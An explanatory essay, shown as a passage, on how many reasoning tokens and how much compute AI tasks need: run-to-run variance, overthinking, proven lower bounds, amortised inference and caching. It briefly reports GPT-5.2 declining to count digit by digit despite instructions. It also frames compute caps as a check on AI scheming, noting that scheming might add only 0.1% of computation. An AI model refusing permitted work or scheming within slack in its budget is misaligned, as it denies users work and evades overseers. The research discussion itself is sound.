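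Real running times may not follow this formula. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) studied a solver that starts from a random setting of the variables and repeatedly adjusts it, and found that a different family of curves, the Weibull distributions, fitted its running times best. Finding the right curve for a new solver and a new instance requires running that solver on that instance repeatedly.

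### How much token use varies between runs

Language models also make random choices, because they usually draw each token from a set of likely ones. An agent works through a job over many steps, so one early difference can lead it to take a completely different route.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models, all released in 2025, four times on each of 500 programming tasks. When a model repeated a task, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times its lowest. Token use varied most between runs on the tasks that used the most tokens.

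*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar spread with ten runs per task. The run with the most input tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest, and the ratio was above two in 72% of cases. Rewording a task affects token use less. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7% but did not change how much the runs varied.

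Using more tokens usually didn't improve accuracy. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the next fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used more tokens, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens per task. A run's token count may therefore be much higher than the agent needed.

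### Long reasoning on easy questions

Reasoning models can also use many tokens on questions that need almost none, which researchers call overthinking. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) includes an output of about 2,400 tokens from a model asked for the largest of 12, 45, 23, 89 and 34, which can be found with four comparisons. Phi-4-reasoning, a small model from Microsoft, averaged 6,066 tokens on a set of easy problems, 16 times as many as the version without reasoning training, and was less accurate. Asking it to be concise cut this to as few as 2,235 tokens, but accuracy fell from 72% to 68%.

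Much of the surplus comes after the model has reached its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five models and five sets of questions, models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after settling on a final answer, mostly to recheck or restate it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reported substantial overthinking in all six models it tested. The amount varied between runs of the same model on the same question.

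Whether reasoning is wasted also depends on the model. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compared 14 models on simple questions and found that reasoning helped most in models with fewer than about four to eight billion parameters. But a small model can also reason at length and still fail. *OckBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% right, while the largest model in the same family used 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The larger model uses 17 billion parameters per token, so by the usual rule of thumb it did less than half as much arithmetic per question as the small one.

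### Where to put the cap

A cap near the typical amount of computation stops hard instances and unlucky runs before they finish, while a cap high enough for them far exceeds what most runs need. In the heavy-tailed example, a cap at 100 times the median still stops one run in 20, though half of all runs use 1% of the cap or less.

Token limits involve the same choice. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising a limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another test on 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved no answers and harmed one, and average use rose by only 2.9 tokens. Nearly every answer fitted within 1,024 tokens, so the 4,096-token limit left at least three-quarters of the allowance unused on nearly every question. That surplus is far too large for a cap meant to leave no room for scheming, because scheming might add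 only 0.1% by Carlsmith's estimate.

A separate cap for each instance would avoid the choice, but the operator would have to know in advance how hard each instance is. Experts rated Bai and colleagues' programming tasks by how long a professional developer would need, but the ratings only weakly predicted token use. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

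## How many reasoning tokens does a language model need?

One way to find out how many tokens a question takes is to make a model reason more and more briefly until it gets the answer wrong. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with 31 prompts, which included requests to be concise, limits on words, tokens or steps, and instructions to write only numbers, ignore grammar or reason in Chinese. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of 500 mathematics questions. Those models are long out of date, so the pattern in the results now matters more than the scores.

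Response length affected accuracy much more than style did. On one set of questions, telling GPT-4o to ignore grammar shortened its average response from 586 tokens to 189 but lowered its accuracy only from 81% to 79%. When it gave only the final answer, its accuracy was 42%.

### A threshold for each question

On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the answer right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer. Only two of the 31 prompts broke the pattern. Lee and colleagues proposed that every question has a threshold like this, which they called its token complexity:

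a(X) = 1 if t(X) ≥ τ(i, π), and 0 otherwise.

Here X is the response of model π to question i, t(X) is its length in tokens, and a(X) is 1 if the answer is right. The threshold, τ, depends on both the model and the question. On a set of school-level word problems, τ averaged 18 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

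Lee and colleagues estimated the threshold for each question by grading all 31 responses and choosing the length that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The thresholds classified 90% to 97% of responses correctly, depending on the model and the question set. Some of this accuracy is automatic, because if a model never gets a question wrong, a threshold of zero classifies every response correctly. Lee and colleagues also tested each threshold on the same responses they had used to choose it.

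This method can't set a cap in advance, because it needs many graded answers to the same question. Asking the model to predict the threshold didn't work well either. In one test, GPT-4o was told to estimate the minimum number of tokens and then keep to that estimate. The lengths of its responses had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the thresholds, where 1 would mean both ranked the questions identically. Telling it instead to ignore grammar, with no mention of difficulty, gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.54.

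Accurate predictions would save many tokens. If GPT-4o could have used exactly the threshold number of tokens on each word problem, it would have averaged 24, compared with 190 when told to be concise. Lee and colleagues came closer to this ideal on a harder set of problems by having the model first answer without reasoning, then reason at length only if that answer was wrong. But this requires a way to check whether the first answer is wrong.

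### The shortest correct answer

Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and keep the shortest correct response. *TRiMS* (2026) defines a question's "Minimal Sufficient Length" as the value that the average length of this shortest response approaches as the number of attempts grows. This value depends on the particular model's distribution of responses, so further training can change it.

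It also counts lucky guesses. If a model sometimes answers a yes-or-no question without reasoning, then given enough attempts it will answer correctly using no reasoning tokens. This is the same problem as with the program that only prints "943".

A survey of capability metrics by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a measure that accounts for lucky guesses. Applied to tokens, it divides the number of tokens in an attempt by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If a 100-token attempt is right one time in ten, a correct answer takes 1,000 tokens on average. A 600-token attempt that is right nine times in ten takes about 667 tokens per correct answer, so the longer attempt is the better choice. The calculation assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer and stop.

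The length of the shortest known correct response can fall quickly. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked this length while training a reasoning model on mathematics problems. Over about 55 training steps, the average length of the shortest correct responses found so far fell from about 5,500 tokens to about 1,000. Some of that drop came from making more attempts, because a running minimum can only go down. By the end, the model's typical response was still about 5,400 tokens longer than its shortest correct ones.

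Studies disagree about whether such lengths reflect a question's difficulty. *Critical Thinking* (2025) had models simulate a simple machine that moves between states as it reads a string of symbols. The best reasoning length increased with the number of moves but hardly at all with the number of states, which fits the idea that models use tokens to keep track of a sequence of steps. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length seemed to follow a maze's difficulty when the maze resembled those in the training data, but the correlation vanished for mazes generated in less familiar ways. The paper concludes that length depends on how far a question is from the training data. If so, the length of a chain of thought on an unfamiliar question may be a poor measure of how much computation the question requires.

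### A limit on what one token can draw on

Only a proof can show that a shorter chain of thought is impossible, however many experiments have failed to find one. Such a proof needs an exact description of the machine. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a description called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It is based on the hypothesis that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can combine only a limited amount of information when it produces a token.

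A BAPO produces a token in four steps:

1. Cut the text at some point into a first part and a second part.
2. A function f reads the first part and passes on a bits of information about it, without seeing the second part.
3. A function g, which does see the second part, gives each token in the first part a score. The b tokens with the highest scores are passed on too, along with their positions.
4. A function h combines the a bits, the b tokens and the second part to produce the next token.

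The result must be correct for every position of the cut. The three functions can be arbitrary, however hard to compute, but a and b must stay fixed as the input grows. Because the limit is on communication, a table of stored answers gives no advantage.

Some tasks need very little communication. One is parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. If the string is 101101 and the cut comes after the fourth digit, f counts three 1s and passes on one bit meaning "odd". The second part, 01, contains one more 1, so h outputs "even". One bit is enough for a string of any length, so a BAPO can solve parity without any reasoning tokens.

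Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, is harder. The function h would need how many more 1s than 0s the first part has, and a fixed number of bits can't encode that for strings of every length.

With a chain of thought, the BAPO adds each new token to the text and repeats the four steps. Tomlinson and colleagues define a task's token complexity as

c(n) = min over P of max over x of tokens(P, x),

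where P is any BAPO with fixed a and b that solves every instance of size n, and x is any of those instances. This is the number of tokens that the best such machine uses on its hardest instance. Lee and colleagues used the same name for a threshold on a single question, measured for a single model.

### Why a short chain of thought fails

Suppose f can pass on only one bit, and the first part of the string is 111, 011 or 001. One bit allows only two messages, so f must send the same message for at least two of these first parts. Say these are 111 and 011, and that both are followed by 001. The first string, 111001, has four 1s and two 0s, so the answer is "yes". The second, 011001, has three of each, so the answer is "no". But h receives the same message and the same second part in both cases, so it can tell the strings apart only from the tokens that g selects.

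The proof makes those tokens useless by adding the same padding, with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, to both first parts in the positions that g scores highest. Every token that g selects is then padding, so h outputs the same reasoning token for both strings. At the next step g may select other tokens, so the proof uses more padding to cover those. If the chain of thought is short enough compared with the string, there is enough padding for every step. Both strings then lead to the same reasoning and the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

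The number of reasoning tokens needed for Majority therefore grows at least in proportion to the length of the string, written Ω(n). Tomlinson and colleagues proved similar bounds for two other tasks.

In triplet matching, the machine must decide whether two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of a fixed number. If the fixed number is 10, the list 4, 1, 7, 9 has a match, because 4 + 7 + 9 = 20. A list of n numbers takes Ω(n) tokens. In reachability, the machine must decide whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another. A network with m links takes Ω(m) tokens.

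Constant factors matter here too. For majority, the construction in the proof gives a minimum of roughly

n/(4^(a + 1) × b)

tokens. With a = 0 and b = 2, that is about 12 tokens for a string of 100 digits. With a = 10 and b = 10, it is one token for every 42 million digits, so for any string a person would type, the bound says nothing. The theory treats a and b as constants and doesn't supply values for a real model.

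### How many tokens are enough

Proving an upper bound requires finding a chain of thought that works, and the BAPO is too powerful for this purpose. It can solve any yes-or-no problem with n + 1 reasoning tokens, even one that no computer can solve, by writing out a second copy of the input. Wherever the cut then falls, one side contains a complete copy, and the function that reads that side can give the answer because nothing limits what it can compute.

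Tomlinson and colleagues closed this loophole by requiring that a BAPO with the same limits could also produce the output of f. The lower bounds still hold for this restricted version, and its upper bounds are more realistic.

| Task | Lower bound | Upper bound | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, n digits | Ω(n) | O(n log n) | Keep a running count of the 1s in binary |
| Triplet matching, n numbers | Ω(n) | O(n) | For each number, write the partner it needs and whether the list contains it |
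| Reachability, n points and m links | Ω(m) | O(n²) | After each point visited, rewrite the status of every point |

For 100 digits, the counting method takes about 700 tokens, because it writes a seven-digit binary count 100 times and then compares the total with half the length. The method works with a = 0 and b = 2, for which the lower bound was about 12 tokens. Even with the machine fully specified, the minimum could be anywhere between about 12 and 700 tokens. Real language models can write a count such as 57 as a single token, so the logarithmic factor would probably disappear.

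For reachability, the upper and lower bounds match only when the network has close to the maximum number of links. It is not known whether reachability in a sparse network requires as many as n² tokens.

Some tasks require reasoning tokens, but far fewer than the input contains. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the machine has to follow a certain number of jumps. In the list 4, 1, 5, 3, 2, starting at position 1 leads to 4, then 3, then 5. The machine writes down each stop, so three jumps take three tokens, and twenty jumps take twenty, even in a list of a million entries. If the number of jumps grows with the list, no BAPO with fixed a and b can solve the task without a chain of thought. A rule that allowed a set number of reasoning tokens for each input token would allow far more than such tasks need.

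### What GPT-5.2 used

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested the three tasks on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, using 250 "yes" instances and 250 "no" instances at each input size of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101. With reasoning turned off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. At the low, medium and high effort settings, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size.

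Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more reasoning tokens, 8,000 to 9,000 on majority and triplet matching at size 101, but its accuracy on the larger majority instances was only about 75%.

A BAPO can find the largest number in a list, or check whether two strings are equal, without reasoning tokens. On both tasks, GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens levelled off as the inputs grew. On a third such task, finding the last even number in a list, it kept rising, though to much lower levels than on the hard tasks. The theory assumes that a model can identify positions in its input perfectly. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 did this poorly and used extra tokens to compensate.

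The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to write out its steps in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words helped only partly at the larger sizes, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy even at size 101. So 200 words are enough for GPT-5.2 on instances like these. The failures at 100 words are weaker evidence that 100 are too few, because a better prompt or more training might make 100 enough, and the proven bounds are too loose to rule that out.

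On the majority task, the written steps hardly helped. GPT-5.2 often gave a wrong total immediately or declined to count digit by digit, even when the prompt told it to. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained or instructed the model not to reveal its reasoning. With hidden reasoning turned on, the model solved the same task almost perfectly, so the refusals don't reflect how hard the task is.

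### Bounds borrowed from ordinary computers

Known limits on running time also imply limits on reasoning tokens, at least in principle. A transformer runs on an ordinary computer, and a forward pass over n tokens takes at most about n² steps. If a model could solve a task with c tokens, the computer would therefore have solved it in about c × n² steps. So if every program for the task needs at least t(n) steps, the model needs at least about

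t(n)/n²

tokens.

A task that provably takes n³ steps would need about n tokens, and the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such tasks exist. For most tasks people care about, though, the best proven lower bound is close to n, the time it takes to read the input, and dividing that by n² gives less than one token. Even the new lower bound for matrix multiplication would give less than one token, because it is only about N^1.125 for an input of N numbers, well below N².

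This method doesn't work for BAPOs, because their functions are allowed to do things that no computer can. Running time limits total work, while the BAPO bounds come from how little information can reach each new token.

### A different description of the same networks

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses another simplification. Components called heads carry out a transformer's attention step, each of which normally uses information from many positions at once. In a hard-attention transformer, each head uses only the position with the highest score.

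One head can be enough even when the answer depends on every digit. To decide whether a string consists entirely of 1s, a head can look for a 0, and the answer is "yes" if there isn't one. But fixing a single digit as 0 settles the answer to that task, whatever the other digits are. Amiri and colleagues proved that if a hard-attention transformer can solve a task with a chain of thought much shorter than the input, there is always a way to settle the answer by fixing only some of the digits. Parity can't be settled this way, because changing any one digit changes the answer. It therefore needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to n.

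A BAPO, a simplified model of a transformer, solves parity with no reasoning tokens, while another simplified model needs them. Both results are correct. In practice, transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings unless they can write out intermediate steps. Some theoretical designs can represent the solution without these steps, but ordinary training seldom finds it. A trained model may therefore need reasoning tokens even if the same architecture could solve the task without them, given ideal parameters.

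Amiri and colleagues also proved linear lower bounds for finding the median of a list and for finding the middle digit of a product. A chain of thought that multiplies two n-digit binary numbers by the school method takes about n² tokens. They describe another chain of thought, based on a faster method, that takes about n log n tokens, which is close to their lower bound of Ω(n).

Small transformers trained on parity, with strings of up to 500 digits, still succeeded when they wrote the running result after every third digit instead of after every digit. The number of tokens still grows linearly with the input, as the theorem requires, but it is a third of what writing the result after every digit would take. It is an open problem whether a more realistic description of transformers would allow chains of thought that grow more slowly than the input.

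### Tokens and human working time

The theorems cover tasks with a clear input size, which most jobs for AI agents don't have. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), instead measures a task's size by the time a skilled person would need. For each of 211 software-engineering tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, it plots the fewest tokens that any observed agent used to solve the task against that time. The results come from 20 models on the software tasks and 11 on the cybersecurity tasks, the newest from April 2026.

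Agents used more tokens on tasks that take people longer. As a rough guide, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. It also describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens were proportional to human time, an hour-long task would use only 60 times as many as a one-minute task, so the round figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

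One task, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In the suite of shorter cybersecurity tasks, about 8% of tasks were solved only when agents had at least 10 million tokens.

Because the trend appears even among the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that the work a task requires sets a minimum number of tokens, and that wasted tokens don't fully explain the trend. The evidence for a minimum is weaker than the evidence for the trend. A successful run shows that its number of tokens was enough, but the lack of a successful run with fewer tokens doesn't prove that fewer would fail. Longer tasks probably also have fewer successful runs, which would raise the lowest token count observed for them. AISI also warns that the variation around the trend is large, that the time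 humans take is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that the minimum may change as models improve.

Failures are even harder to interpret, because a model that fails within one token budget may succeed with a larger one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual, counting everything the models read and wrote. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' method assigns an infinite threshold to a question that a model never solves, so some of the FrontierMath problems would have had infinite thresholds at 1 million tokens and finite ones at 10 million.

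Extra tokens don't always help. On a set of difficult medical questions, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million improved the score by only 0.3 points. On a broad set of expert-level questions, a higher limit added 15.5 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they weren't. A model may therefore need fewer tokens if it gets this feedback as it works.

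### Which figures belong to the task?

METR defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least an agent has to spend to reach a given score. The thresholds for mathematics questions, the 200 words for GPT-5.2 and AISI's cheapest runs are all estimates of this kind. They describe particular models and prompts, with a limited number of attempts. A success gives an upper bound on the minimum for that model, and also on the minimum for the task if that is taken over all models. None of these experiments gives a lower bound for the task.

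The theorems set a minimum number of reasoning tokens, but only for a stated kind of machine. To solve majority, a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) with fixed bandwidths a and b needs a chain of thought that grows at least as fast as the input, regardless of training. A different description of the machine may change the bound completely, as it does for parity. The theorems also give growth rates, with constants too loose to set a cap.

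Both groups of theorists point out that a model can avoid these limits by using tools. For example, a model can write a one-line program to count the 1s in a file of digits, and the program is the same length for a hundred digits as for a hundred million. The counting still takes work in proportion to the number of digits, but an ordinary processor does it, so a limit on reasoning tokens doesn't cover it.

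## How much of the work can be done before the budget starts counting?

Handing the counting to an ordinary program moves work to another processor, but work can also be moved to an earlier time. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table answers 7 × 8 immediately because they put in the effort of learning it years ago. A budget that starts when the question arrives doesn't include that effort.

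Cognitive scientists and AI researchers call this amortised inference. The name comes from accounting, where a company amortises the price of a machine by spreading it over everything the machine makes. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that most methods for reasoning about probabilities are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. People don't seem to work that way. A well-known photograph of a dalmatian looks like random blotches to most people at first, but once they find the dog, they see it immediately every time.

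People rarely face exactly the same question twice, so Gershman and Goodman tested whether people reuse parts of earlier answers. They described an army whose enemy was trying to bribe its officers. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects, and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal.

Suppose both of a captain's lieutenants have defected. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the captain defected and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if not. Beforehand, the captain was as likely to have defected as not, so the probability that the captain defected is now 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. Someone who then learns that the general's other captain has defected too can use the 84% to work out the probability that the general defected, which is about 80%, without considering the lieutenants again.

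When participants answered a simpler question of this kind first, their answers partly predicted their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. When the harder question came first, the correlation was not significant. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already answered the simpler one. These effects are modest, but they suggest that the work a question takes depends on which questions came before it.

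Besides storing answers for reuse, a system can learn a shortcut that works for questions it has never seen. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) presents algorithms that do this for models that run from causes to observations, such as from diseases to symptoms. The algorithms do extra computation in advance to learn the reverse direction, from symptoms to likely diseases, so they can answer later questions quickly. Other researchers have since trained neural networks to do the same job.

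If the advance work costs F, and each answer then costs c, the average cost of n answers is

F/n + c.

Suppose a search from scratch takes 1,000 operations per question. Training a network takes a million, after which each answer takes 10.

| Questions answered | Average with search | Average with training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,010 |
| 1,011 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

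After 1,011 questions, training has saved at least as much computation as it used. But a meter that starts when the question arrives shows 10 operations per question in every row, including the first, where the average including training is over 10,000.

### Training in place of search

Board games are well suited to measuring this exchange because a program can train beforehand or search for moves during play, and the results of its games show how well it plays. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search improves on the network's choices, and the network then learns from games played with those better moves, so training turns search into parameters.

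Jones then varied the number of positions the agents could search during play from 1 to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent use about 15 times less computation during play without getting weaker. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position, because the agent still has to run its network once to choose a move.

More training reduces the total computation only if the agent will play enough games. If training takes C units of computation and all the games together take G, then ten times as much training changes the total from C + G to 10C + G/15. The new total is lower only if G is more than about 9.6 times C.

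Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, because a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. He was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. But his experiments were small: on a 9 × 9 board, an agent could learn to play perfectly in under three hours on one graphics card. The ratio of 15 to 10 may not hold for other tasks.

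### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to train a network to replace a chess engine's search completely. They collected positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days, or 24 years.

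The researchers trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. During a game, it evaluates every legal move once and plays the one with the highest predicted value, without examining any replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorising positions can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

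Against other programs on the same site, the network was rated only 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign in lost positions, while programs play on, and that programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. When the network's best five moves all seemed almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

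Even without search, the network needs a lot of computation for each move. Each evaluation processes 79 tokens, and a typical position has about 30 legal moves. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, choosing one move takes about 1.3 trillion operations. Even at 100 billion operations a second, that would take 13 seconds, while Stockfish needed 1.5 seconds to examine all 30 moves. The network's advantage is that it can evaluate the moves in parallel, in a fixed number of layers. A cap on search length would allow the network, but a cap on operations might rule it out while still allowing Stockfish.

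Ratings from a tournament among the programs show that training had not replaced all of the search. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| System | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |

In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) call this kind of shortfall an amortisation gap. They studied networks that estimate the hidden causes of data in a single pass, and found that the estimates were worse than those from fully optimising each case. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap in chess. When they varied the number of layers in a smaller version, keeping the number of parameters fixed, the benefit of adding layers levelled off at about 16.

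### Training and reasoning in language models

For language models, the computation at the time of use goes mostly into generating reasoning tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) compares how many tokens models with different amounts of training compute used to reach the same scores. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) technical governance team, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.

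The post builds on an idea from Villalobos and Atkinson. On a graph of training compute against computation per answer, the combinations that reach the same score form a roughly L-shaped line. Near the corner, an operator can make up for less of one kind of computation by using more of the other, but along either arm this no longer works. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer.

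Ruiloba Portilla puts the figure at about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude). In his main example, models with more training compute needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million. That ratio is about 14, which is lower than his estimate but still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates, so some of the difference may come from better training methods.

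Two models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more per token. The amount of reasoning that extra training can replace therefore differs between the two tests.

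Companies use this exchange when they decide how large to make a model. For a given amount of training compute, researchers can estimate the model size that gives the best performance. According to Ruiloba Portilla, companies now choose models smaller than this and train them on more text. This makes training less efficient, but every later answer takes fewer operations. Companies can shrink a model only so far, because common tasks use up the capacity of a model that is too small, and it fails to learn rare and complex tasks however much text it trains on.

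Training also can't remove lower bounds that come from the machine itself, such as those Tomlinson and colleagues proved for reasoning tokens. In practice, though, those bounds are so low that training could remove a lot of reasoning before reaching them.

### Hellman's tables

Stored results can reduce the computation at the time of use without any learning. For example, suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and an attacker knows how it encrypted a particular message. The attacker can try every key, which takes up to N steps and almost no memory. Or the attacker can encrypt that message with every key in advance, store all N results and look up the right key in a single step.

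*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) introduced a method between these extremes. After about N steps of preparation, it finds a key in about N^(2/3) steps, using about N^(2/3) stored entries. It arranges the results of the preparation in chains and stores only the two ends of each.

A small example uses whole numbers from 0 to 99 instead of keys. Let f(x) be the last two digits of x² + 1. Calculating f is easy, and the task is to go backwards, from f(x) to x. Starting from 12 and applying f repeatedly gives the chain

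12 → 45 → 26 → 77.

The attacker stores only 12 and 77. Later, someone asks for a number x with f(x) = 26. The attacker checks whether 26 is the end of a stored chain. It isn't, so the attacker applies f to 26 and gets 77, which is. The attacker then follows that chain from its start, 12, until reaching 26. The number just before 26 is the answer, 45, since 45² + 1 = 2,026.

Longer chains save more memory but take more steps to follow. They are also more likely to merge, because two chains that reach the same number are identical from then on, which wastes space. With m chains of t steps each, this waste becomes serious once m × t² exceeds N. Hellman therefore set both m and t to N^(1/3). One such table covers only about one key in N^(1/3), so he used N^(1/3) tables or more, each with a slightly different version of f so that chains in different tables can cross without merging.

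For N = 2^60, that means 2^20 tables, each with 2^20 chains of 2^20 steps. At a billion steps a second, preparing them takes about 37 years. After that, finding a key takes about 2^40 steps, or 18 minutes, and the tables fit in roughly 16.5 terabytes. These tables would cover only a little over half the keys, because the chains overlap, but doubling their number would raise that to about 80%. In a test with 1,024 keys, Hellman found 81% of them with 20 tables.

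The same method allows other combinations of T steps and M stored entries, as long as T × M² is about N². For N = 2^60:

| Stored entries | Steps to find a key |
|---|---|
| 2^30 | 2^60 |
| 2^40 | 2^40 |
| 2^50 | 2^20 |

A system that is capped at 2^40 steps and starts with nothing precomputed has about one chance in a million of finding a 60-bit key, because 2^40 is about a millionth of 2^60. If it already has Hellman's tables, it would probably find the key within the same cap, or a small multiple of it.

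Fixing the amount of storage doesn't determine the minimum either. According to *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025), the best proven lower bound is that T × M must be at least about N. For N = 2^60 and 2^40 stored entries, that requires only 2^20 steps, about a million times fewer than Hellman's method takes. Hellman's analysis assumes that f behaves like a random function. For functions that don't, *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) describes a version by Fiat and Naor in which T × M³ is about N³. With the same N, that allows 2^45 steps with 2^45 entries.

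Hellman also estimated what his method would cost against the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher at the time, which had 2^56 keys. A machine costing about $4 million would spend a year preparing its tables and then find 100 keys a day. Spread over five years, its parts would cost about $2,500 a day, or $25 per key found. After allowing for cheaper parts and other expenses, he estimated roughly $10 per key, compared with $5,000 to find one by trying every key. But he warned that this assumes enough work to keep the machine busy. If it found only one key a month, the parts alone would cost about $75,000 per key.

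### Reusing a model's earlier work

Language models also reuse stored results, and most commercial services routinely offer this. *AgenticCache* (2026) lists several levels of reuse: the model's internal results for a piece of text, complete answers to earlier questions, and general plans for recurring tasks.

When a model processes a token, it calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again in the attention step for later tokens. A service can save these for a long document or a set of instructions and load them when another request begins with exactly the same text. The model then processes only the new part, although it still has to compute attention from the new tokens to the old ones. The saved keys and values work only for the model that produced them.

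Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to process a text and store the results for five minutes. Reusing those results in a later request costs a tenth of the normal price. The table shows the charge for a 100,000-token document as the equivalent number of tokens at the normal price, assuming every question arrives before the stored results expire.

| Questions about the document | Without storage | With storage |
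|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 135,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 215,000 |

With storage for an hour, the first charge is twice the normal price, so storage saves money only if the user asks at least three questions. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five-minute storage period runs from the start of a request. If the model takes four minutes to answer, the user has about a minute left to ask the next question. After a longer pause, the same question can cost nearly ten times as much to process.

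*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80% across four models. Most of the savings came from storing one large block of instructions that every request repeated. The wait for the first token of a response fell by 6% to 31%. Caching doesn't change the number of tokens in a request, so a token cap counts a 100,000-token document in full whether the model processes all of it or loads nearly all of it from storage.

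### Thinking before the question arrives

A service can also have a model reason about a document in advance. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into background information and a question. They first gave the model only the background and asked it to draw conclusions that might be useful, then later gave it those conclusions with the question. If the background described a shop's sales, for instance, the model might work out the weekly total before anyone asked.

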